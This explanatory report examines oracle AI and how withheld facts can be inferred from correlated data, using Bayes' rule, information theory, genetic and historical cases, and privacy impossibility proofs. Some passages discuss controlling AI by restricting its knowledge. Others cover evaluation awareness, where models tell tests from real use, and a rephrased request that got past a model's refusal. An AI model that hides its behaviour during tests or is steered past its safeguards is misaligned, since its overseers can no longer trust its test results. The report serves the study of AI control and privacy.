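# How oracle AI systems can infer withheld facts from correlated data

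## What it means to withhold a fact from an oracle AI

This report follows Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), who defined an oracle AI in *Thinking inside the box* as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They worried that a system much more intelligent than people would have great power to pursue its goals, including flawed ones, and that nobody had found a general way to make such a system safe. Limiting it to answering questions seemed more manageable. After reviewing various methods of control, they concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

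One way to reduce that danger is to restrict what the oracle knows. Its developers could leave weapons science out of its training, keep personal records away from it, or give it no information about its own circumstances. However, a withheld fact, meaning one that someone has deliberately kept from a system, usually has correlated data around it. These data do not state the fact, but how likely they are depends on what the fact is. For example, a prescription does not name a disease, but some prescriptions are far more common among people with a particular disease. A system that is good at prediction may therefore infer the fact without being given it.

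### How far present-day language models are oracles

The 2012 paper was about a machine that did not exist. The nearest thing in use today is a large language model, a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text and replies in text. On its own, such a model affects the world only through the people who read its output. Much of its everyday use looks like consulting an oracle. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a study of 1.5 million conversations, in which 49% of consumer messages were "Asking", 40% were "Doing" (drafting, planning, programming) and 11% were "Expressing". Much of the "Doing" arguably fits the definition too, since a user who requests a draft letter still has to send it.

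The resemblance weakens once developers build a product around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes models from systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. In July 2025 OpenAI released an agent that, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, combined a remote browser, a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive. By October 2026, whether a product was an oracle could depend on a setting. NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Can Now Fill Out Forms And Send Messages In Chrome* (2026) reports that ChatGPT in Chat mode reads the user's open browser tabs to improve its answers, while in Work mode it controls those tabs to send messages, fill out forms and download files.

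A user cannot always tell from outside whether an oracle is agentic. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) calls an oracle agentic if it can pursue a goal by itself (splitting it into parts, generating intermediate queries, deciding when to stop) or access an environment. In both cases the caller just gets a response. This matters for withholding because a system that writes its own intermediate queries can look for information that nobody gave it.

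Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, want to build something closer to the original idea. Their proposed "Scientist AI" combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities. It is a research plan, and they acknowledge that even a system that only answers questions can change events, as when a forecast influences the election it is about. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, doubt that such an oracle would stay unique and isolated for long, because if someone can build one, others presumably can too.

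### Where an oracle gets its information

Information reaches a language model from three places: its training data, the prompt, and search or other tools.

To train a model, developers collect and filter text, expose the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and then refine it on smaller, more specific datasets and on feedback about its outputs. Training produces a set of weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside the network. The weights are not a list of facts, so a developer cannot simply look up whether the model has learned a particular one. The most direct way to withhold a fact during training is to filter it out of the text beforehand.

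The prompt is everything the model receives along with a question, including the operator's instructions and any attached documents. It also includes memory, because memory supplies material at the time of use. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the sources can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and content from connected applications such as Gmail. A one-line question may therefore reach the model along with years of the user's correspondence.

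Tools let the system fetch information that is in neither its weights nor the prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers give models access to external databases of recent facts partly to avoid repeating the whole training process. A model that can search but otherwise only answers is still close to the 2012 definition, although its search queries are messages to the outside world. For instance, ChatGPT may use a remembered location or dietary preference to word a query.

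Closing one of these channels is not enough if the same fact, or data correlated with it, can come in through another. A system with search may still find a document that developers filtered out of its training data. Conversations can also become training data later, because OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models when the relevant setting is on.

AI systems can also infer more from the same information than they once could. Reasoning systems use additional computing power when answering a question and write out intermediate steps before they give the answer. They can combine a pattern from training, a detail from the prompt and a figure from a search to draw a conclusion that none of the three contains.

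### Two meanings of withholding

People use "withholding" to mean either keeping a fact from the system or making a system that has the fact keep it from its users.

ChatGPT's memory controls let a user withhold a fact either by asking the system not to mention it or by removing it. Selecting "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a piece of information but leaves the original source in place, so the fact remains available to the system. To remove the fact, the user has to delete the saved memory and the chat where it first came up, then check the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), stored files and connected applications. These steps cover only the places where the information itself appears. If a user deletes every mention of a pregnancy but leaves a conversation about folic acid and the price of cots, the system still has a strong hint of the pregnancy.

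The second task is difficult in its own way because the system often cannot tell who is asking. Mattsson and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, that they wanted to make a coworker unhappy and asked for strategies. The model declined. They then wrote as someone who suspected a coworker of planning such behaviour and wanted to be prepared, and the model listed typical patterns with examples of what each might sound like. Anyone with bad intentions can send the second message. The researchers use this single exchange with one model to motivate a formal argument, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same weakness more generally, noting that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

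An oracle AI might infer a fact that its developers withheld from it, and users might infer a fact that the AI withholds from them by combining its answers with auxiliary information, meaning whatever they already know from elsewhere. Preventing one kind of inference does not guarantee preventing the other. For example, a model that has never learned a person's diagnosis can still answer questions about drug interactions in a way that lets the person's neighbour guess the diagnosis.

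### What people want to withhold

Hazardous technical knowledge is the most discussed case. General-purpose AI systems can provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, and in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Such safeguards typically leave the knowledge in the model and restrict its release. Developers can also try to keep the knowledge out of the model by filtering examples of it from the training data. This is hard because dangerous science builds on ordinary science, so a model that is useful to a chemist has already learned many of the facts that dangerous science builds on.

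Private details about individuals are different, since a particular person's income or illness can't be deduced from general laws. An oracle AI can still infer these details because they correlate with others, such as an address, an age or a list of purchases, and because many of those look harmless on their own.

Developers may also want to keep from a system certain facts about its own situation, especially whether it is in a test or in real use, so that they get honest test results. Only the first task makes sense here, because the system itself is the party that is not supposed to know. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test when nobody has announced one, makes those results less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had more commonly distinguished tests from real-world deployment over the preceding year, and warned that dangerous capabilities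 could go undetected as a result. Test designers cannot withhold all the relevant evidence, because the test questions are part of it. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking their Scientist AI for predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence, so that it reasons from an assumption instead of being kept ignorant.

### Inference and memorised text

When an oracle states a fact that its developers meant to withhold, there are two possible explanations, and they call for different remedies. The model may have repeated a memorised passage that contained the fact, in which case the filtering missed a document that the developers can find and remove before they train the next model. Or the model may have inferred the fact from documents that didn't state it, in which case there is no passage containing the fact to remove.

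The second case is called inferential leakage. It is the change in what an observer can correctly believe about a withheld fact after seeing data or answers that do not state it. Confident guesses that turn out to be wrong do not count. Leakage comes in degrees. An observer who goes from giving the true answer a one-in-a-thousand chance to giving it a one-in-two chance has learned a great deal but is still uncertain.

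It can be difficult to tell whether a system inferred a fact or found it stated in its data. Checking requires searching everything the system received for a statement of the fact, which outsiders can rarely do because developers disclose limited and inconsistent information about training data. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of inference unless the experimenter controlled the data.

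A small table illustrates inference without memorisation. Suppose a clinic publishes its patient numbers for three villages but wants to withhold how many people in one of them, Easton, have epilepsy, because the number is small enough to identify someone.

| | Asthma | Diabetes | Epilepsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield | 14 | 9 | 3 | 26 |
| Easton | 11 | 12 | (hidden) | 24 |
| Westbrook | 8 | 7 | 4 | 19 |
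| Total | 33 | 28 | 8 | 69 |

A reader can work out the hidden number from Easton's row, since 24 minus 11 minus 12 is 1. If the clinic also hides Easton's diabetes figure, the reader can use the epilepsy column instead, where 8 minus 3 minus 4 is also 1. Hiding Northfield's epilepsy figure as well does not help, because the reader can calculate Easton's diabetes figure from the diabetes column and then use Easton's row again. The clinic must hide a fourth entry, Northfield's diabetes figure, to keep the reader from calculating the exact number. Even then, the totals show that the number lies between 0 and 4, and a reader who knows that Northfield has three epilepsy patients can still subtract to get 1.

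Nobody stated the hidden entry, but the reader could calculate it from just the remaining figures and, in the last case, one piece of auxiliary information.

Researchers can ask how much information the remaining data carry about any withheld fact. The clinic's table determined the number when one entry was hidden, but left five possibilities when four were hidden.

Whether the system can extract that information is a separate question, because data can determine an answer that a given observer cannot work out. Mattsson and colleagues prove a result of this kind for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both players have the full table of payoffs, which determines the best strategy for each, but computing that strategy may be too hard for a player with limited computing power. This depends on a widely held but unproven conjecture about which problems are inherently hard to speed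 up. If an oracle publishes the defender's best strategy but not the attacker's, then in almost all such games the attacker can find his own by solving a set of linear equations, which is an easier kind of problem.

Removing more data also makes an oracle less useful. The clinic removed four of its nine entries to make one of them harder to infer, and a doctor who wanted the diabetes figures for Northfield can no longer get them. Since an oracle's only use is to answer questions, the loss is the number of legitimate questions it can no longer answer well.

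## How correlated data reveal a missing fact

The clinic's remaining figures let a reader calculate a hidden entry exactly. Most correlated data are weaker evidence. Each piece makes the withheld fact a little more or less likely, so an observer has to combine many pieces. Probability theory gives the rule for combining them, and information theory gives an upper limit on how much anyone can learn from them.

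### Combining clues with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a theorem about how far a clue should move a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the clue if the fact is true, divided by its probability if the fact is false. Suppose 10% of the people in a town have a certain illness, and 60% of those who have it buy a particular skin cream, compared with 20% of everyone else. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. An observer who learns that someone in the town bought the cream should raise the odds that the person is ill from 1:9 to 3:9, or a probability of 25%.

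Each further clue multiplies the odds again. If the clues are independent and each is three times as likely when the fact is true as when it is false, the probability rises quickly.

| Clues seen | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3:9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9:9 | 50% |
| 4 | 81:9 | 90% |
| 6 | 729:9 | 98.8% |

The table assumes that every clue points to the illness, which is rarely true of real people. Not buying the cream is also evidence. Among people with the illness, 40% don't buy it, compared with 80% of people without it, so not buying it halves the odds of illness. If there are ten such products, someone with the illness will on average buy six and skip four. Tripling the odds six times and halving them four times raises them from 1:9 to about 5:1, a probability of 84%. With twenty products and the same proportions, the probability is 99.6%. Weak clues become strong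 evidence mainly when there are many of them, as there are for a system trained on much of the internet.

"Independent" here means that buying one product does not make buying another any more likely, either among people with the illness or among people without it. Clues that overlap add less. Suppose that half the townspeople, whether ill or not, always buy two of the products together or not at all, while the other half choose each one separately. After the first purchase, the probability of the second is 80% if the person is ill and 60% if not. The second purchase's likelihood ratio therefore falls from 3 to 4/3, and the two purchases together raise the probability of illness to 31% instead of 50%. If everyone bought the products as a pair, the second purchase would add nothing. An observer who overlooked the overlap would still arrive at 50%, but the extra confidence would be mistaken,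 so it would not count as inferential leakage.

Documents can also reveal a fact in combination when none of them gives any hint of it alone. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and publishes the result in one document. A second document records only whether the answer to a yes-or-no question matches the coin, with heads counting as yes. A reader with both documents can work out the answer, but seeing only one doesn't change the odds. A reviewer who checked each document separately for hints of the withheld fact would therefore approve both.

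### Measuring how much the data contain

A likelihood ratio describes one observation. For a whole dataset, researchers use mutual information, the average number of bits by which seeing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If X is the withheld fact and Y is the data, then:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the fact before seeing the data, H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward, and I(X;Y) is the mutual information.

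Erlich and Narayanan (2013), in *Routes for breaching and protecting genetic privacy*, use the same units to describe the search for an anonymous person among 310 million Americans. The searcher starts with 28.2 bits of uncertainty. Learning the person's sex removes 1 bit, and learning the ZIP code removes up to 13.8. Learning the state removes 5 bits, but none if the searcher already has the ZIP code, because of the same overlap problem. By their figures, sex, ZIP code and full date of birth add up to 29.6 bits, more than the 28.2 needed. Yet they cite an estimate that this combination singles out only somewhat more than 60% of Americans. This is partly due to chance. Even if 29.6 bits meant some 810 million equally common combinations, about a third of 310 million people would share theirs with someone else.

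In the town, the observer's uncertainty about whether a person is ill is 0.47 bits, and a record of whether that person bought the cream reduces it by an average of 0.05 bits. For someone who bought the cream, the uncertainty rises, because the probability of illness goes from 10% to 25%, which is closer to an even chance. The average still falls because more people didn't buy the cream, and their probability of illness drops to about 5%.

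An average can also make a serious disclosure look trivial. If 1% of people with an illness take a certain drug and nobody else does, a record of who takes it provides, on average, only about 0.003 bits of information about whether a person has the illness. But the record reveals with certainty that the few people who take the drug are ill. Low mutual information therefore doesn't guarantee that every individual is protected.

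### Two limits on inference

The data-processing inequality is a theorem that no computation on the data can add information about the fact. If someone computes a result Z from data Y, and has no other access to the fact X, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is mutual information. Y and Z together carry exactly as much information about X as Y alone, because Z was computed from Y. They also carry at least as much as Z alone, so Z cannot carry more than Y.

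An oracle AI's training text, its weights and its answers form a chain of this kind. Its answers cannot carry more information about a withheld fact than everything it received, including prompts and search results. If all of that had no mutual information with the fact, no system could infer the fact from it, however intelligent. This condition is hard to meet, because most facts about the world have effects that somebody writes about.

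Fano's inequality turns a shortage of information into a minimum rate of error. When the fact has M equally likely values, anyone who guesses it from the data must be wrong with a probability of at least

1 − (I(X;Y) + 1) / log₂ M

If a withheld fact has 1,024 equally likely values, identifying the right one takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the data carry 4 bits about the value, the error rate is at least 1 − (4 + 1)/10, or 50%, whatever method the guesser uses.

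The true error rate is often higher, depending on how the bits are spread. Four bits might mean that the data always narrow the field to 64 candidates, so a guess is wrong more than 98% of the time. Or the data might give the exact value in 40% of cases and nothing in the rest, so the error rate is about 60%. Both datasets carry the same amount of information on average, but only the second reveals anyone's exact value. Many private facts, such as whether someone is pregnant, have a yes-or-no answer. For these, M is 2 and the formula never rises above zero, so this form of the inequality guarantees no protection.

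### James Watson's missing gene

James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, released his genome publicly in 2008 but asked for one gene, APOE, to be left out. According to *Challenges of web-based personal genomic data sharing*, he was concerned about its association with late-onset Alzheimer's disease. In 2009 Nyholt, Yu and Visscher showed that his APOE status could be predicted from the DNA on either side of the gap.

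They could do this because people inherit DNA in long stretches, so variants that lie close together tend to occur together. Geneticists call this linkage disequilibrium. *The Chills and Thrills of Whole Genome Sequencing* (2013) gives the basic formula. If two variants have frequencies p and q, they occur on the same copy of a chromosome with probability pq + D, where D measures the linkage and is zero when the variants are independent. Suppose a hidden variant has a frequency of 15% and a visible neighbour has one of 20%. Without linkage, 3% of chromosomes would carry both. If D is 0.10, 13% do. A chromosome with the visible variant then has a 65% chance of carrying the hidden one, compared with 2.5% for a chromosome without it.

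Researchers get those frequencies from reference panels, collections of DNA from other people in whom both sites are visible, because Watson's own genome does not contain them. This auxiliary information made the prediction possible, and it was already public, as was the name of the gene Watson wanted withheld. Erlich and Narayanan rate this type of inference as feasible for someone with some knowledge of genetics, using a regular computer and existing tools.

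Accounts differ on how much anyone learned about the missing gene. *The development of large-scale de-identified biomedical databases in the age of genomics* describes a model that inferred it "with a high degree of confidence", while *The Chills and Thrills of Whole Genome Sequencing* says only that its variants can be inferred probabilistically. It is safest to call the gene "predictable". Erlich and Narayanan report that the informative markers were about 15,000 DNA letters from the gene. In response, they report, a stretch of two million letters around the gene, several hundred times its length, was removed from the published genome.

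Even deleting a person's whole genome would leave some of the evidence, because relatives share DNA. *Privacy in the Genomic Era* (2014) describes methods that reconstruct the DNA of people who never had a test from their relatives' data and the same kind of public reference data.

### Share prices and the hydrogen bomb

Armen Alchian was an economist at RAND, a research organisation that did military work, in the early 1950s. The United States was developing a new hydrogen bomb, and Alchian wanted to know which metal it used. A colleague who knew refused to tell him. As he recalled in an interview, he then spent about ten minutes with a government yearbook, looking up which companies produced each candidate metal, and asked a stockbroker for their share prices. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's share price had risen sharply. He circulated a memo naming lithium, and the head of RAND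 had him withdraw it.

Lithium was the right answer. The original memo no longer exists, but Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, repeated the exercise with prices from newspaper records. He regards this as confirming Alchian's result, though his figures support a more modest version of the story.

Alchian remembered the share rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December. Records show it at $3.50 in mid-September 1953 and $5.125 on the last day of the year, slightly below its price at the start of January 1953. It reached $8.875 just before the test of 1 March 1954 and $13.125 three weeks after it. The price Alchian remembered from December therefore dates from after the test. The share did rise before the test, including a gain of almost 49% in January 1954, and none of the other shares Newhard tracked had a comparable rise. But if Alchian wrote early in January, as his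 account allows, he had much less evidence than he later thought.

Alchian also had the advantage of starting with a list of only about four metals. Choosing among four equally likely options takes 2 bits of information, while picking a metal from the whole periodic table would have taken several more. The options were not equally likely either, since a popular science magazine had called lithium "the H Bomb metal" in 1952. On 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that lithium was the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb, but it is unclear whether that article came before or after Alchian's memo.

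The share price could have carried the information only if some of the buyers had it, because a price computed from traders' orders cannot contain more information about the secret than the traders have (the data-processing inequality). Newhard suggests that private knowledge spread gradually among investors, at a time when the law did little to restrict insider trading. But investors without private knowledge also had reason to buy. Lithium Corporation earned $113,071 in the first nine months of 1953, up from $16,446 in the same months of 1952, and industry wanted lithium for greases and ceramics. Both explanations predict a rising price, so the rise is weaker evidence of private knowledge than it looks.

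The story may also be famous because the guess was correct. If an unrelated order had raised the beryllium producer's share price that winter, Alchian might have written an equally confident memo, and nobody would have had a reason to suppress it.

### The silence of the physics journals

The absence of data can also reveal a withheld fact. The New York Review of Books, drawing on the historian David Holloway, recounts how the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded in 1942 that the United States had a secret project, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

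Under Bayes' rule, silence in the journals is strong evidence of a secret programme if it would be very likely with one and very unlikely without one. The second condition was doubtful, because physicists might have moved to other war work. The Soviet Union had itself suspended nuclear research in 1941 for this reason. If the probability of silence was 95% with a secret nuclear project and 30% with only ordinary war work, someone who started at even odds should end up 76% confident that there was a secret project. That is a reasonable basis for a warning, but it leaves a 24% chance of being wrong.

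Flerov could notice the gap because he knew what the journals should have contained. According to the Nuclear Museum, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered a new form of fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei, in 1940. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* records that he had also published measurements in the same line of research as Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, so he presumably had a good idea of who should have been publishing. A reader without this background would have thought only that the journals were thin.

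The authorities had done little to hide the censorship. TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced a "voluntary censorship" of publications, that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice. Britain held papers back as well. The Register's *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (2007) quotes a November 1940 letter with which the government adviser Peter Blackett sent the Royal Society four papers on uranium fission that had been withheld from publication for secrecy.

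The letter's effect on Soviet policy is uncertain, perhaps partly because the government had other sources. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), a spy in London had confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb. Officials with access to that report already had some of what Flerov inferred, so the journals were much more informative to him, since he presumably hadn't seen it.

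Withholding a fact can itself leave a trace of this kind. If a developer removes every document on one narrow subject from an otherwise complete collection of text, a capable system may be able to infer from the gap that something is missing and roughly what it concerns, though not the details. The censors of 1942 similarly kept the content of the physics secret but revealed that it was important.

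### How far intelligence can replace data

In all three cases, people needed fairly little data about the secret because they already knew a lot that was relevant. A much more intelligent system might need even less, though how much less is disputed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, imagines in his essay *That Alien Message* (2008) a civilisation of very intelligent people who receive a slow series of images from outside their universe. With years to study each image, they work out a great deal about the senders' world. He then makes the extreme claim that a superintelligence watching webcam footage of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

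A single uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains more than seven million bits, but hardly any of them concern gravity. A viewer can read the apple's height in each of three frames and calculate one acceleration, measured in pixels per frame squared. Converting this into metres per second squared requires the camera's frame rate and the size of the apple. For an apple near the ground, Einstein's and Newton's predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion, which is far less than a pixel. The likelihood ratio between the two theories is therefore almost exactly 1, so the frames leave their relative odds almost unchanged.

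If the system is considering general relativity at that point, it arrived at the theory through its own mathematics and its preference for simple laws. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim, which is only that the theory would be under consideration. His argument is plausible as a claim about how early a strong reasoner could think of the right hypothesis, but it does not show that the reasoner could tell from three frames which hypothesis is right.

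The opposing argument starts from Bayes' rule. An ideal reasoner's accuracy in prediction depends on its starting assumptions, its data and how accurately it calculates. A system that rewrites its own program can improve the calculation, but once it calculates the odds correctly, only more data will help. On this view, governments should worry less about AI systems that improve themselves and more about who has access to data. If the argument is right, withholding data also looks like a promising way to control an oracle.

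The data-processing inequality guarantees a limit on what can be inferred from data, but the argument doesn't establish how high that limit is. Sotala makes this point about prediction generally in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* He accepts that noise accumulates, that small measurement errors grow until a weather forecast becomes useless, and that looking further ahead can take exponentially more measurements, but he argues that none of this implies humans are anywhere near the limit. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, quoted at length in a 2016 preprint of Sotala's paper, goes further and concludes from the same facts that more computing power doesn't help beyond a certain horizon, because "uncertainty dominates".

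Lawrence's point applies best to forecasts, but most withheld facts concern the present or the past. Watson's APOE gene was not going to change, so errors about it could not grow over time. In such cases, inference is limited by how weakly the available data are related to the fact. For two quantities that follow a bell curve, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. An R² of 0.5 gives 0.5 bits, and an R² of 0.9 gives only 1.7. Erlich and Narayanan put a person's exact height at 5 bits, so an estimate that accounted for half the variation in height would supply a tenth of this.

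How easily a system can infer a withheld fact also depends on the type of fact. A general law leaves traces in many kinds of data and has a short description, so a system that favours simple explanations can infer it from many different sources. A randomly chosen ten-digit passcode leaves traces only in records of its use, and without those even the best guesser has a one in ten billion chance of getting it right on a given attempt. Most personal facts fall between these extremes. Sotala's preprint describes a similar distinction drawn by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who hold that experts can develop sound intuition only where stable relationships link cues to outcomes. They consider such relationships fairly strong in medicine and close to nonexistent in long-range political forecasting. A withheld diagnosis is therefore easier to infer than the result of an election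 ten years away.

There is some evidence that skill can make up for missing data. In a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, volunteers answered questions such as whether Russian forces would enter Kharkiv by a certain date. The preprint reports that the best of them, called superforecasters, were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts who could read classified information, which means that the analysts were extracting much less from their data than it contained. The superforecasters also predicted events 300 days ahead better than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. But the superforecasters and the analysts were different people with different habits, so finding out how much the classified documents helped would require giving them to some superforecasters and not to others.

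Genetics offers a cleaner comparison because the data can stay the same while the method changes. Earlier methods for predicting hidden variants used simple correlations, such as those between pairs of neighbouring sites. *Privacy in the Genomic Era* reports that a 2015 study by Samani and colleagues made far more powerful inferences by using correlations among larger groups of sites. The published DNA had always contained this information, so people who judged what was safe to publish by what the older methods could recover had underestimated the risk.

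At the other extreme, as with the payoff tables mentioned earlier, the data may determine a fact that is too hard to compute. If someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and publishes the product, the product determines both primes, so Fano's inequality allows an error rate of zero. Yet no publicly known method could find the primes on an ordinary computer in any practical amount of time, and encryption in everyday use depends on this difficulty.

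Nobody designed the correlations in ordinary text to be hard to exploit, so there is no comparable reason to expect them to resist a better system. If today's model fails to infer a withheld fact, a stronger model might still succeed with the same text. To rule that out, a developer would need an upper limit on the mutual information between the fact and everything the model receives. Calculating the mutual information directly would require knowing how probable every possible body of text is under every possible value of the fact, and nobody knows that for a collection the size of the internet.

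## What the impossibility proofs on private data show

Statisticians and computer scientists have worked on a version of this problem since the 1970s. A census office wants to publish useful figures about a population without revealing facts about particular people. Similarly, an oracle's developer wants to give the oracle useful text, or release useful answers from it, without revealing a withheld fact. Ideally, both would have a guarantee that holds no matter what the observer already knows. Several proofs show that no useful release of data can have this guarantee. Weaker guarantees are possible, but each depends on an assumption about the data or the observer.

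### Dalenius's goal

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a standard for statistical databases, which answer questions about a population while keeping individual records private. Under his standard, nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from the database that they couldn't have learned without it. In Bayesian terms, consulting the database should not change the odds of any fact about that person.

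Officials who worked with Dalenius already doubted that anyone could remove the risk of disclosure entirely. In the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978), they adopted his formal definition of disclosure. But they noted that almost any table about a population reduces uncertainty about the people known to belong to it, and that eliminating all risk would mean releasing fewer statistics, perhaps none.

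*Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) uses an example to show why the goal cannot be achieved. Suppose the exact height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is private, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. An observer has heard that "Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman". This auxiliary information reveals little about her height on its own. But if the database gives the Lithuanian average as, say, 66 inches, the observer learns that she is 64 inches tall.

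Removing her record from the database wouldn't help, because the observer can work out her height even if she was never in it. Adding noise to the average helps only a little. If the published figure is off by half an inch, the observer's estimate of her height is also off by half an inch.

### How the proof works

*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) generalizes this example into a theorem about useful databases.

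Dwork and Naor first define usefulness. They imagine a list of yes-or-no questions about the data and write the correct answers as a string of bits, w. A release is useful if an analyst can learn most of w from it and could not have predicted w beforehand. This excludes a database that returns nothing or only noise, which would protect everyone's privacy perfectly. They measure unpredictability by min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely value. If the best possible guess at w has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, w has a min-entropy of 10 bits.

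The proofs leave the definition of a privacy breach almost entirely open. A breach is any string that passes a chosen test, and the test can be any program that compares the string with the real database. For example, it might accept a patient's correct diagnosis. But the test must be hard to pass for someone who knows only what such databases are generally like, because otherwise there would be no secret to protect. The real database must also contain something that would pass, so that there is a secret to reveal.

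The main step is to construct the auxiliary information. Dwork and Naor imagine someone who can see the whole database and picks from it an ℓ-bit secret, y, whose disclosure would count as a breach. This person also computes w and feeds it, along with a random seed, into a standard cryptographic tool called a randomness extractor. The output is a string r that is as long as y and looks random to anyone who doesn't know w. The auxiliary information consists of the seed and y ⊕ r, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ.

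Suppose the secret is 1011 and r is 0110. The auxiliary information then contains 1101. That value alone reveals nothing about the secret, because each of the 16 possible secrets would produce 1101 with some value of r. But someone who can also consult the database learns w, computes r from it, and recovers the secret, since 1101 ⊕ 0110 = 1011. The earlier example of two documents about a coin toss works the same way with a single bit.

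The theorem compares an attacker who has both the release and the auxiliary information with one who has only the auxiliary information. The first attacker's probability of success exceeds the second's by at least

1 − (γ + μ + η + 2^−ℓ)

Here γ is the probability that the database contains no suitable secret, μ is the best chance of a breach from the release alone, and η measures how far r is from truly random. If γ and μ are each 1%, η is 0.1%, and the secret is 20 bits long, the difference is almost 98 percentage points.

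Noise in the answers complicates this but doesn't prevent it. The person preparing the auxiliary information doesn't know which noisy version of w the attacker will see, and a slightly different version could produce a different r. Dwork and Naor therefore use a fuzzy extractor, which produces a helper string along with r. Anyone with a close enough version of w can use the helper string to recover exactly the same r, much as an error-correcting code restores a message with a few wrong letters. The helper string could itself reveal part of the secret, so they compute it from a noisy version of w that the database might have released anyway. By the same reasoning as the data-processing inequality, the helper string cannot reveal more than such a release would.

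This result is surprising because encryption can meet a standard very similar to Dalenius's. Dwork attributes the difference to the key, which the recipient of an encrypted message has and an eavesdropper lacks. A database's legitimate user and its attacker may be the same person, so the attacker can use whatever the user learns to infer private facts. An oracle AI has the same problem whenever it cannot tell which users have bad intentions.

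### How likely such auxiliary information is

The proof requires the min-entropy of w to be somewhat more than three times the length of the secret, and higher still if the answers are noisy. A largely predictable database can therefore expose only short secrets this way. The theorem also gives no guarantee for a single yes-or-no fact. Anyone can guess one with at least a 50% chance of success, so the formula gives no positive difference. The construction still works for one bit, as the coin toss shows.

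Dwork and Naor call their attacker "arguably contrived". The attack needs a string made by combining a secret with the answers of one particular database, and nobody is likely to come across such a string. Whoever made it would already have to know the secret and could simply have stated it.

Ordinary auxiliary information is more worrying, because people often make comparisons like the one about Terry Gross, such as saying that a colleague earns twice the average for her profession. The DNA panels that exposed Watson's APOE status were public for reasons unrelated to him. The proof shows that nobody can promise safety without assuming something about what the observer knows, but it doesn't show that a typical release will reveal a typical secret.

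That assumption is particularly hard to justify for an oracle AI. A large language model is trained on more auxiliary information than its developers can list. A filter that removes people's heights in feet and inches would miss the sentence about the average Lithuanian woman. Developers also can't rely on the attack needing too much computing power. Dwork and Naor point out that their attacker needs little, provided that finding a secret in the full database is easy.

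### Why no useful release is private in every possible world

Dwork and Naor's proof requires somebody to supply the revealing string. In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proved a related theorem that doesn't need such a string, in which the connection between the release and the secret comes from how the data arose.

Suppose a sensitive question has k possible answers, and a release is useful at least in the minimal sense that a reader could use it to tell k possible databases apart almost every time. Then there is some probability distribution over databases for which all k answers are equally likely before the release, but a reader of the release can pick the right answer almost every time. One such distribution includes only k databases, each equally likely, that the reader can tell apart and that each give a different answer to the sensitive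 question. A reader who recognises the database then also knows the answer.

For example, suppose a town publishes the approximate number of residents with a stomach infection, accurately enough to distinguish 20 cases from 400. The sensitive fact is whether the cook at the school canteen was infected. If outbreaks reach 400 cases only when the cook is ill, a figure near 400 reveals that the cook was infected. The same figure would reveal almost nothing about the cook if the cook's health had no connection to the size of the outbreak. So nobody can tell whether the figure protects the cook's privacy without knowing how the infection spreads.

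The theorem implies that any proof of privacy for a useful release must rule out, by assumption, some ways the data could have arisen. A statistician can often defend the assumption that the cook's health has little to do with the total. A developer who wanted a similar guarantee for an oracle would have to defend assumptions about how a withheld fact influenced what people wrote across the internet.

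### What differential privacy promises

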